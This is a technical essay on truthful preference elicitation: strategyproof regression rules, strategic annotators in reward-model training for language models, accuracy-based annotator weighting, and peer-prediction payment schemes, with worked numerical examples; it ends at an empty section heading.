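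With the best-known member of the family, the *resistant line*, no coalition can lie in a way that benefits all its members. This method, developed in the 1970s to limit the effect of outliers, takes a group of respondents at the left of the graph and another at the right, and finds the line for which the median error in each group is zero. Two different lines cross at most once, so if a coalition changes the line, the new one is entirely above or entirely below the old one for at least one of the groups. Suppose it is above. Before the coalition lied, at least half of that group's reports were on or below the old line, so the median error can be zero for the new line only if one of those respondents lied upwards. The new line is further from that person's true value than the old one was.

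Chen and colleagues extend this method to any number of characteristics, using one group of respondents for each coefficient. The groups must be geometrically separable. With two or more characteristics, it is unclear whether an analyst can always find such groups without excluding most respondents.

The absolute-error rule remains group-strategyproof if the analyst gives people different weights or adds a convex penalty to the total, as long as neither depends on the answers. An analyst can therefore correct for an unrepresentative sample, or pull extreme estimates towards the middle, without giving anyone a reason to lie. But this result doesn't cover a penalty whose strength the analyst estimates from the answers, which is how multilevel models usually work. It also doesn't extend to other quantiles. When the analyst is estimating a single number, using the 40th percentile of the answers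 gives people no more reason to lie than using the median, but regression on the 40th percentile can reward a lie.

### The price in accuracy

A truthful rule usually fits honest answers less closely than least squares does. The standard measure of this loss is the rule's total squared error divided by the smallest possible total, in the worst case over all possible answers. For a single number, the median has a ratio of up to 2. If 51 people want 0 and 49 want 100, the median is 0 and the total squared error is 490,000, while the mean of 49 gives 249,900.

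Minimizing ordinary absolute errors can do far worse in a regression. Suppose a town fits what people would pay for buses as a fixed amount per trip. A hundred people take one trip a month and would pay nothing, and one person takes 99 trips and would pay $99. An amount of zero minimizes the total absolute error but leaves a squared error of 9,801, compared with about 99 for least squares. With n respondents, the ratio of the two squared errors can be close to n, and Chen and colleagues showed only that no strategyproof rule guarantees a ratio below 2. For a sample of 1,000, the best possible guarantee could have been anywhere from 2 to 1,000.

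Huang and colleagues closed this gap in September 2026. Their rule minimises

Σ √τ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|,

where y_i is respondent i's answer, ŷ_i is the model's prediction for them, and τ_i is their leverage. Because leverage depends only on public characteristics, Chen and colleagues' theorem on weights applies and the rule is group-strategyproof. Its squared error is never more than d + 1 times the minimum, where d is the number of coefficients. The sample size doesn't matter. In the example of the frequent rider, the rule sets the amount at $1 per trip, with a squared error of 100.

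For the proof, let r* be the list of errors under least squares, r the list under the new rule, and H the hat matrix. We write ‖r‖² for the sum of the squared errors in r.

1. **Split the errors.** Any list of errors has a part that the model could have fitted, Hr, and a part that no choice of coefficients can remove. The second part is the same for every choice, and under least squares it is all that remains. So ‖r‖² = ‖Hr‖² + ‖r*‖².
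2. **Bound the avoidable part.** Write W(r) for the weighted sum that the rule minimises, Σ √τ_i |r_i|. An error of one unit for respondent i adds a piece of length √τ_i to Hr, so ‖Hr‖ ≤ W(r).
3. **Use the fact that the rule minimises W.** The least-squares line was also available, so W(r) ≤ W(r*).
4. **Add up the leverages.** They sum to d, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives W(r*) ≤ √d ‖r*‖.

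Together these steps give ‖Hr‖² ≤ d‖r*‖², and therefore ‖r‖² ≤ (d + 1)‖r*‖². (According to the paper, the researchers came up with the weighted rule and a GPT model derived this guarantee.)

For a straight line, d is 2 and the squared error is at most three times the minimum. In the bus example, the rule gives the same line as minimizing ordinary absolute errors. Its squared error is about 234, compared with 200 for least squares, so using a rule that rewards honesty raises the squared error by 17%.

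No strategyproof rule, or random choice among such rules, can guarantee a ratio below d + 1 for every set of public characteristics. The worst case has d + 1 respondents and a model whose predictions for them must add up to zero. If their true values add up to t instead, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly, for a total squared error of t²/(d + 1). Huang and colleagues show that strategyproofness raises the total to t², on average over a large range of answers.

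The guarantee concerns accuracy and does not limit how much one respondent can influence others. The person who takes 99 trips has a leverage of 0.99 and alone sets the amount per trip. If they answered $198, the imputed value for everyone else who uses the buses would double. They have no reason to give that answer if they care only about their own prediction.

### What chance can add

A weaker requirement, that lying must not benefit a respondent on average over the rule's random choices, allows more accurate rules. Lying may still help for some draws. When the model is a single number, the designer can toss a coin to use either the mean or the answer of one randomly chosen respondent. With n respondents, someone who shifts their answer by one unit moves the mean by 1/n, so they gain at most 1/n in the half of cases where the rule uses the mean. They also have a 1/(2n) chance that their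 false answer becomes the outcome, in which case they lose a full unit. This expected loss cancels the largest possible expected gain. The mean gives the minimum squared error and a random answer gives twice the minimum in expectation, so the overall ratio is 1.5, compared with 2 for the median.

Huang and colleagues extend this to regression. Their lottery selects about half as many respondents as there are coefficients, forces the model to fit those respondents' answers exactly, and fits everyone else by least squares with whatever freedom is left. For a straight line, it selects one person with a probability of half their leverage. In general the ratio is

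2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. With ten coefficients this is about 1.83, while a rule without chance can't guarantee better than 11. No other lottery has a better worst case.

The result depends on respondents' dissatisfaction growing in proportion to the error. If it grows with the square of the error, a small lie hurts them very little when the lottery selects them, but they still gain from moving the least-squares fit slightly closer to their true answer, so the lottery is no longer truthful. No lottery can then beat d + 1, so randomizing does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

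For every other power of the miss, some lottery does better than d + 1, but the designer has to know which power applies, and real respondents probably don't all share one. The rule without chance is safer because it requires only that people prefer smaller misses to larger ones.

### What people do under a manipulable rule

An analyst could instead keep least squares and let respondents compete by exaggerating their answers. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) shows that when answers must stay within a limited scale, an equilibrium always exists, in which nobody can gain by changing their answer, and every equilibrium gives the same fitted line. Some strategyproof rule would have produced that line from honest answers. Under the mean, for example, the equilibrium outcome is the median of the true ideals and n + 1 evenly spaced phantoms.

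So once people have finished exaggerating, the analyst has false answers and a result that a truthful rule could also have produced. The result can also be inaccurate. Suppose nine residents want a budget of 100, a tenth wants 90, and the town takes the mean. The tenth answers 0 and gets 90, because the scale stops at 100 and the others can't raise their answers to compensate. The total squared error is 900, ten times what honest answers would have given. For a single number, this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of respondents, and for regression it has no upper limit.

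Real people may not reach the equilibrium. In *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2012, published in a journal in 2015), Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz compared least squares with the resistant line in a laboratory experiment at the University of Valencia. They divided 96 students into groups of eight, assigned half the groups to each rule, and had them play 48 rounds. In each round, the members of a group had public incomes of 2, 4, 6, up to 16. Each also had a private "contribution", equal to their income plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. They each reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the computer fitted a line to the eight reports. Each student earned 5 units minus the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction for them, or nothing if the distance was more than 5.

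| Average result | Least squares | Resistant line | Honest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Intercept of the fitted line | 1.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 | |

Students misreported about twice as much under least squares as under the resistant line, which is the truthful rule, and their lies didn't cancel out. The least-squares line was too flat, so it overpredicted for people with low incomes and underpredicted for those with high ones. Misreporting was largest at an income of 16, where reports were off by 4.23 on average, compared with 1.48 under the resistant line. Students also earned 12% more under the resistant line, even though least squares is more accurate when everyone is honest.

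The differences in misreporting, slope and earnings were statistically significant, although there were only six groups under each rule. But the instructions for least squares included two worked examples in which a student earned more by lying. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do once they know that lying can pay than of whether they would discover this themselves. Under the truthful rule, people's reports were still off by 1.32 on average, although they could only lose by misreporting.

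### When respondents care about other people's predictions

The regression results so far assume that respondents care only about the prediction for themselves. The respondent at 10 km shows what happens when that assumption fails. Their true ideal is still 60, the other four respondents are honest, and the average resident lives 4 km out.

| What the respondent at 10 km wants | Least squares: honest answer → best lie | Absolute errors: honest answer → best lie |
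|---|---|---|
| A prediction of 60 for themselves | 56 → 60 | 60, and no lie helps |
| A common budget as close to 60 as possible | 44 → 52 | 46.5 → 56.5 |
| High imputed preferences at 1 km | 38 → 47.6 | 39.75 → 47.25 |

Under both methods, the best lies for the common budget and for the imputed preferences are an answer of 100 in one case and 0 in the other. Using absolute errors removes only the first kind of lie and makes the common budget slightly easier to move. Huang and colleagues' weights don't help because they lead to the same lines.

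Using the median of the predictions as the budget wouldn't help either. When the predictions lie on a straight line, their median is the prediction for the resident at the median distance. If that distance is also 4 km, the respondent can still raise the budget from 46.5 to 56.5. The fitting rule and the decision rule are each strategyproof on their own, but the two combined fail the test med(r, l, h), because each extra unit in the answer moves the outcome by a quarter of a unit.

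Dekel and colleagues study a more general version of the problem, in which each person answers about many points and wants the model to agree with them on every one. Their example is a search company that pays people to score how well web pages match a query. An animal lover might give the car maker's site an unfairly low score for "jaguar" to help pages about the cat.

Minimising absolute errors is no longer truthful here, even if the model is a single number. Suppose two raters each score three pages, and the model has to give every page the same score. The first rater's honest scores are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. With three 0s and three 1s, the tie-breaking rule picks 0, which differs from the first rater's honest scores on two pages. If this rater scores all three pages 1 instead, the outcome changes to 1, which differs from those honest scores on only one page.

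Dekel and colleagues propose a rule, called *project-and-fit*, that exaggerates on the raters' behalf. It first finds the model that best fits each person's own answers and replaces the answers with that model's predictions. It then fits a common model to those predictions. The first rater's scores automatically become 1, 1 and 1, so that rater has nothing to gain by lying. The rule is group-strategyproof when the model is a single number or a line through zero with one characteristic. Its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a smaller multiple.

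The remedy fails even for a line with both a slope and an intercept. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one person has true values of 1 and 0 at two points, and reduces their average error from 0.625 to 0.5 by reporting 1 at both. They conjecture that for models with two or more coefficients, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every possible model are dictatorships, which always adopt the same person's preferred model. A dictatorship can fit the others arbitrarily badly, even when another model would fit everyone almost perfectly. If the conjecture is right, a designer with such a model has to use payments, accept some lying, or give up any guarantee of accuracy.

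If a rule fits only a single number, everyone receives the same prediction, so caring about other people's predictions is the same as caring about one's own. This is why the median of copied answers works for the bus budget. With a second coefficient, one person's prediction can rise while another's falls, and respondents can use their answers to trade one against the other.

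## Strategic feedback in learned reward models

Truthful fitting rules work worst in the case of training language models on human feedback. Companies fit a scoring function with a great many coefficients to the choices of a few annotators, who are the respondents here, and then train the language model to give everyone the responses that score well. An annotator may well care what the model tells other people.

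### From comparisons to a score

To turn annotators' choices between pairs of responses into scores, developers rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the score of response y, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the sum of

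log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The scoring function is the reward model. One way to build it is to replace the last layer of an existing language model with a layer that outputs a single number.

The developer then trains the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the response's score and β is the strength of the training. Small changes in the scores can therefore matter a lot. If β is 10 and one response scores 0.3 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 20.

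Halpern and colleagues say a reward model has to generalise in three ways: from the responses people compared to new responses, from the developer's prompts to the prompts users will write, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population. The third is imputation in the usual sense. The standard reward model ignores who made which choice, so it imputes the same preferences to every user. The other two extend an annotator's influence further, since a choice between two answers about taxes can shift the scores of answers on other topics that have similar features.

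People can exaggerate a preference even when they only choose between two responses, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley–Terry model. Someone with a slight preference for formal answers might honestly choose the formal one 60% of the time. By choosing it every time, they would appear to have a much stronger preference than they do.

### Borda count and the third answer

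The *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century, ranks options by how often voters prefer them to the alternatives. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. Suppose a developer had unlimited comparisons and could give every response its own score. Halpern and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry fit would then rank responses exactly by Borda score:

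1. At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference to the total loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the candidates z.
2. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher r.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied this old result to AI training and pointed out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport. Suppose five annotators compare three answers, A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator compares all three pairs, so each answer appears in ten comparisons.

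| Comparisons won, out of ten | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| One supporter of B claims to prefer C to A | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With honest feedback, the fitted score for A is about 0.3 higher than the score for B. The lie removes this lead, even though the liar hasn't changed their answer about A and B and a majority still prefers A. If the original language model produced A and B equally often and β is 10, honest feedback makes A about 21 times as likely as B, while the lie leaves them equally likely.

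Language models tend to produce the same answer in several wordings, which makes such lies more powerful. Suppose the candidates include a second version of C, which everyone ranks just below the first. If everyone chooses honestly, A wins 11 comparisons and B wins 10. If the same annotator puts both versions of C above A, A drops to 9 wins and B comes first.

Some developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. In the three-answer example, a lie by one supporter of B then has no effect, because A still beats C by three votes to two. But if both supporters of B lie, C beats A, and the three answers tie with one win each.

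Real reward models also share coefficients between responses, so the Borda result holds only approximately. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every annotator prefers one response but a linear reward model gives the other a higher score. This can happen because the model fits one set of coefficients to all the comparisons, and a few common kinds of comparison can dominate the fit. As with negative weights in regression, annotators can't always be sure that choosing a response will raise its score.

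### One annotator against the rest

Kleine Buening and colleagues study strategic annotators in a model where k annotators each label n pairs of responses that the developer has selected. Each annotator values a response as a weighted sum of its d known features, using their own weights, which may be negative. Honest annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while dishonest ones choose as if they had different weights. All annotators care only about how the finished system behaves, and the developer wants to maximise their average welfare.

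Suppose one annotator cares only about plain language and another only about citations. Response a scores 1/2 on both features, while response b scores 3/4 on plain language and 0 on citations. If both annotators answer honestly, a has a total value of 1 and b has 3/4, so a method that maximises total welfare picks a. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike citations as much as they like plain language, the two annotators' preferences about citations cancel out and the method picks b, which raises the first annotator's true value from 1/2 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off annotator.

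The damage can be much greater if there is a feature nobody cares about. In a version of their example with ten annotators, nine give accuracy a weight of 1 and the tenth gives wit a weight of 1. Response a has an accuracy of 1 and no wit. Response b has an accuracy of 0 and a wit of only 0.01, but it scores 1 for bullet points, which nobody values. If all ten annotators are honest, a wins by 9 to 0.01. But the tenth can instead choose the response with more bullet points nearly every time, as if giving bullet points a weight of 10. Response b then wins by 10 to 9. Total welfare falls from 9 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01.

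This worst case depends on the other annotators having mild preferences compared with the largest weight the method allows. If each of the nine put a weight of 10 on accuracy, a would total 90 and the lie would fail. The developer could also scale everyone's weights to the same overall size, which would stop the bullet-point lie but ignore real differences in how much people care. Scaling wouldn't stop the lie about citations, because b would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

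### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that truthful voting rules are very limited. If voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that a strategyproof training method can do very badly:

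1. Treat each option in an election as a response with a feature of its own, so that annotators can rank the responses in any order.
2. Suppose each annotator values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0.
3. A strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, it must either always follow the same annotator or never choose more than two of the responses.
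4. If it always follows one annotator, let that person rank a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The method picks a, with a total value of about 1, although b would have given about k.
5. If it only ever chooses between two responses, let those be ones that nobody values. The total is then close to 0.

With ten annotators, a strategyproof method can end up with a tenth of the best possible welfare. Randomizing doesn't help. Suppose k annotators each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Following a randomly chosen annotator gives a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would give about k.

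More labels don't improve this worst case, because it can occur even when the developer knows everyone's preferences exactly. A developer can avoid this worst case only by ruling out some of the situations the argument relies on, for example by assuming single-peaked preferences and using a median rule.

### A median of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust the features independently. More precisely, the average feature values that the system could produce must form a box, so that any level of one feature is compatible with any level of the others. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has five steps:

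1. For each annotator separately, find the feature weights that make that person's choices most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the annotator's choices reflect. It shrinks as the annotator labels more pairs.
3. For every way of picking one point from each region, take the median weight on each feature. This gives a set of possible medians.
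4. Value each possible behaviour of the system by the lowest score it gets from any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the behaviour for which this lowest score is highest.

If the developer knew everyone's stated weights exactly, the result would amount to a separate vote on each feature. The system would have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight, and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. The method would then be strategyproof, because an annotator who likes citations can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like them more.

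The box assumption is essential, since otherwise annotators can trade one feature against another. Suppose the system can give only an accurate but long answer or a short but vague one, and three annotators have these weights:

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 4 | 3 |
| Second annotator | 1 | 5 |
| Third annotator | 2 | 0 |
| Median | 2 | 3 |

The short answer wins by 3 to 2. If the first annotator claims not to care about brevity, the median weight on brevity drops to 0 and the accurate answer wins, as the annotator wanted. Such trade-offs are common in language models' answers, since a thorough answer is usually longer and a cautious one is often less direct.

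In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, so a small incentive to lie remains even with the box assumption. An estimation error can give a feature the wrong sign, and a false answer might prevent this. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i can gain at most

C · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying, where C is a constant. The coverage term κ_i is small if the pairs that annotator i labelled reveal their opinion of everything the system might do. It depends only on the pairs, so the annotator can't change it by lying. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as many labels from each annotator.

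The second bound limits how far average welfare falls short of the best possible. If κ* measures how well the labelled pairs cover the best behaviour, for the annotator whose pairs cover it worst, the shortfall is at most

C · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

The first term comes from using medians instead of averages, and the second from estimating the weights. The bound holds both for honest annotators and for annotators who follow a strategy that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the other annotators do.

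The first term shrinks as more annotators take part, but only if the median approaches the average. That assumption is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average. If 60% of people slightly dislike a feature and 40% love it, the median stays negative however many annotators the developer adds, even though the average is positive.

The second term increases with the number of annotators, so each annotator has to label more pairs to keep it small. With 100 annotators and 15 features, each annotator would have to label 15 million pairs to bring k√(d/n) down to 0.1, ignoring the constant, the logarithm and the coverage term. The actual loss may be far smaller than this bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that every method has a worst-case loss of at least order √(d/n), which lacks the factor k. But the guarantee is much better suited to a small panel whose members each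 answer many questions than to a large crowd whose members each answer a few.

### When pooled labels are truthful

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training, in which the developer pools everyone's labels and fits a single set of scores. It assumes that the finished system chooses one response from pairs like those in the training data, with the probabilities given by the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Everyone's average welfare is then the same as if the system picked a random annotator for each pair and followed that person's choice. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, pooled training is strategyproof.

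Whether a lie about C helps a supporter of B, as it did in the Borda example, depends on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose the system has to choose between A and B, A and C, or B and C equally often, and the liar values B at 2, A at 1 and C at 0. The lie raises the chance that the system chooses B over A from 42% to 50%, but it also raises the chance that it chooses C over A from 18% to 30%, and C over B from 22% to 30%. The liar's average value falls from 1.27 to 1.20, so the lie leaves the liar worse off. The lie helps when the developer trains the system strongly enough that it almost never outputs C, because then the lie affects only the choice between A and B.

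The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues allows one kind of exaggeration when annotators' honest choices are inconsistent. Someone who would honestly choose a response 60% of the time does better by choosing it every time. They can't exaggerate any further, because choosing the response they like less can only hurt them.

A rule that follows randomly chosen annotators ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, for example when most people have a weak preference and a minority has a strong opposite one. They found only limited losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 annotators, pooled training, the truthful rule and the rule that maximised total welfare each left some people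 worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The comparison used preferences fitted to people's recorded choices, so it measures the welfare lost under a truthful rule but doesn't test whether people would lie under the others.

### When annotators don't represent the users

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the population. If they don't, the developer learns only what the annotators prefer, even when the method gets them to answer truthfully. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Their honest feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

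A developer could use survey weights. If low-income students are 60% of the people the chatbot should serve but only 20% of the annotators, each low-income annotator's feedback gets a weight of 3 and everyone else's gets a weight of 0.5. A weighted median would then favour information about the grant if all the low-income annotators want it.

As in other surveys, this is safe only if the developer can check who belongs to which group. Otherwise anyone can claim a low income and multiply their weight by six. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, misreport their demographics or experience to get better-paid work. Someone who wanted to influence a model could tell the same lies.

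Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. Developers could then see wide disagreement over the Pell Grant and look into it. However, this doesn't help if none of the annotators belong to the group in question, and it doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

Even without explicit weights, the choice of annotators determines whose preferences count. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled training weights people by their share of the labels. Their guarantee requires that this share not depend on what people report. When a company learns from its users' ratings, users partly set their own weight, because they choose how often to rate and which topics to ask about. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes could change what a feedback-trained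 model told everyone.

### Rewarding annotators for accuracy

Another approach is to give more weight to annotators who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have annotators state the probability that one response is better than another. The developer updates the model, observes which response customers actually preferred, and multiplies each annotator's weight by

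1 − α × (average squared error),

where α is a small positive number. An annotator who thinks a response has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.40 if they say 100%. Honesty therefore gives them the highest expected weight.

Whether a weighting rule rewards exaggeration depends on its exact formula. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a platform gives a weight of 1 for errors of up to 0.2, 0.5 for errors of up to 0.5, and 0 for larger errors. Someone who thinks an outcome is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 if they report 60%, but 0.6 if they report 80%. The paper also shows that a standard machine learning method, which reduces weights exponentially with the squared error, can reward exaggeration.

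Under the truthful formula, the weighted average of the answers gradually becomes almost as accurate as the best annotator. Its total squared error after T rounds exceeds the best annotator's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2), where N is the number of annotators. For five annotators, this bound allows an average excess error of 0.027 over 10,000 rounds, but 0.27 over 100 rounds. With weekly updates, which Hao and Duan give as an example, 100 rounds take almost two years. The guarantee is of little use over that period, since always answering 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25. The method does better in the 2026 experiments, where the most accurate worker's share of the weight rose above 0.9.

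The approach needs a truth to compare answers with. The 2026 paper uses questions such as whether a road is congested, which the platform can later check against road sensors. In the 2024 version, the truth is the customers' experience, so annotators are effectively predicting other people's preferences. This could help with an unrepresentative panel, because an annotator who understands the customers gains weight even without resembling them. But the annotators who best predict typical customers' preferences get the most weight, so the chatbot might still stop mentioning the Pell Grant.

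Hao and Duan also assume that annotators want as much weight as possible over the whole period, regardless of what they could do with it. A more strategic annotator might build up weight by answering honestly on questions they don't care about, then lie on one they do care about. In the last round, annotators have no future weight to lose, so anyone who cares about the outcome has a reason to exaggerate.

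The developer could instead pay annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions proposals to extend Clarke-style payments to training language models on several people's reward models. But under a Bradley–Terry fit, an annotator's weight depends partly on their own choices, so a Clarke charge no longer guarantees honesty, even if it is scaled to that weight.

Developers could also search for profitable lies directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews a similar method for auctions, in which a neural network is trained to set the rules and penalised for the most profitable lie that a computer search can find. A weak search may miss the best lies, which makes the auction look more truthful than it is. A search over thousands of labels would probably be even harder.

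## Scoring answers against other people's answers

The accuracy weights that Hao and Duan proposed for annotators depend on an outcome that the developer can observe later. Most questions about what people want have no such outcome, so *peer prediction* methods use other respondents' answers instead. They pay each respondent according to how their answer compares with someone else's. This relies on a person's own opinion or experience usually carrying some information about what others will answer.

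### The price of a match

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the original method for product ratings in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), and their numerical example works for buses too. Suppose a new service is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is good, 85% of rides go well, and if it is poor, 45% do, so passengers expect 65% of rides to go well. The town hall asks passengers how their ride went and can't check their answers.

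Paying passengers a dollar for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen peer doesn't work. After a bad ride, the chance that the peer had a good one is

(0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.35 = 53.6%.

This passenger is more likely to match by saying "good". (After a good ride, the same calculation gives 71.2%.)

Miller and colleagues instead treat each answer as a forecast of the peer's answer. If a passenger says "bad", the town hall takes this as a forecast that the peer will say "good" with a probability of 53.6%. If the passenger says "good", the forecast is 71.2%. The passenger's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual answer:

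| Passenger's answer | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

The logarithmic score is *proper*, which means forecasters expect the best score when they state the probabilities they believe. Passengers therefore want the town hall to use the right forecast for them, and it does so when they answer honestly. After a bad ride, the expected score is −0.69 for an honest answer and −0.76 for a lie.

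To turn scores into money, the town hall can multiply them by a fixed amount and add a sum that depends only on the peer's answer, since neither step changes which answer is best. With a multiplier of $10 and a lowest payment of zero, passengers get $2.84 if both say "good", $4.76 if both say "bad" and nothing if they disagree. The method therefore pays only for agreement, and pays more for agreement on the less common answer. Honesty is an equilibrium because a passenger whose peer is honest earns more on average by being honest too. After a bad ride, an honest answer has a 46.4% chance of earning $4.76, which averages $2.21, while a lie has a 53.6% chance of earning $2.84, which averages $1.52. After a good ride, honesty averages $2.02 and lying $1.37.

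### When the designer doesn't know what people expect

The town hall could set these prices only because it knew what passengers infer from their own rides. *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) proves that without such knowledge, no payment based on people's answers can make honesty strictly the best choice for every set of beliefs.

A poll with answers A, B and C illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people in one population form expectations as if they had already seen two As, two Bs and one C. Someone whose own opinion is A adds it to the tally, which becomes 3, 2 and 1. In another population, people start from 3, 1 and 1, and someone whose opinion is B also ends up at 3, 2 and 1. These two people expect the same answers from everyone else, so any payment rule gives them the same best answer, which can't be honest for both.

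Designers therefore need an extra assumption or an extra question. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, assume that people start with shared expectations close to the published results so far. A match on answer x pays C / R(x), where R(x) is the published share of that answer and C is a constant. If C is $1 and 65% of earlier passengers said "good", a match on "good" pays $1.54 and a match on "bad" pays $2.86. After a bad ride, a passenger can expect to earn $1.33 by answering honestly and 82 cents by lying. Someone who never took the bus and knows only the published shares expects exactly $1 from either answer, so the town hall can subtract $1 from every payment and guessers will earn nothing on average. The scheme also requires that holding an opinion raises a person's estimate of that opinion's share by a larger proportion than their estimate of any other opinion's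 share.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks respondents to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn one score for accurate predictions and another for their answer. The answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so it is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. Passengers who had a bad ride predict that 46.4% of rides were bad, while those who had a good ride predict 28.8%. The average prediction lies in between, so passengers who had a bad ride expect it to be too low. They expect a score of about 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good".

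Respondents must still share the same starting beliefs, but the designer needn't know what those are. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, point out that the guarantee holds only for very large samples, and that the exact formula is hard to understand. Their own method, *choice-matching*, pays

λS + (1 − λ)S̄,

where S is the accuracy of the respondent's own prediction, S̄ is the average accuracy of everyone else who gave the same answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A passenger who had a bad ride but says "good" ties part of their pay to predictions by people who had good rides, and expects those to be less accurate. This requires that people with the same honest answer make roughly the same prediction and people with different answers make different ones. Nobody receives anything unless every possible answer has at least one taker among the others. Most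 respondents can skip the prediction, as long as there are a few for each answer who don't.

Choice-matching can use a real choice instead of a prediction. The town hall could let respondents pick a bus pass or a parking voucher, and then give each respondent, with some probability, whatever a random person with the same survey answer picked. A committed driver who claimed to want more buses might then get a bus pass. This version seems better suited to preferences, because people usually know what they like better than they know how others will answer.

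### False answers that help a poll

The Peer Truth Serum can reward lies when the published results are far from what people expect. Jurca and Faltings studied an earlier version and found that such lies need not ruin a poll. Suppose everyone expects 40% of people to favour A, 40% B and 20% C, and the poll opens with one invented answer of each kind. The published shares are then a third each, and a match on any answer pays $3. In one equilibrium, nobody says C, not even those who believe it, because an answer of C would never match another person's. After one person has said A and another B, the published shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. A match on C now pays $5, a match on A or B pays $2.50, and everyone does best by answering honestly.

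In what Jurca and Faltings call *helpful reporting*, respondents never give an answer whose published share is well above what they expect, and they tell the truth once the published shares are close to their expectations. The published result converges to the true distribution of opinions, although more slowly than if everyone had been honest from the start. Faltings and colleagues add that respondents' expectations have to be more accurate than the published result. If they are less accurate, the false answers can push the poll away from the truth.

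However, an inference model needs more than correct totals, because the early answers in such a poll can add up correctly and still misrepresent who wants what. If someone in the small district says A because C is overrepresented, the model also attributes a preference for A to that person's neighbours.

### When everyone gives the same answer

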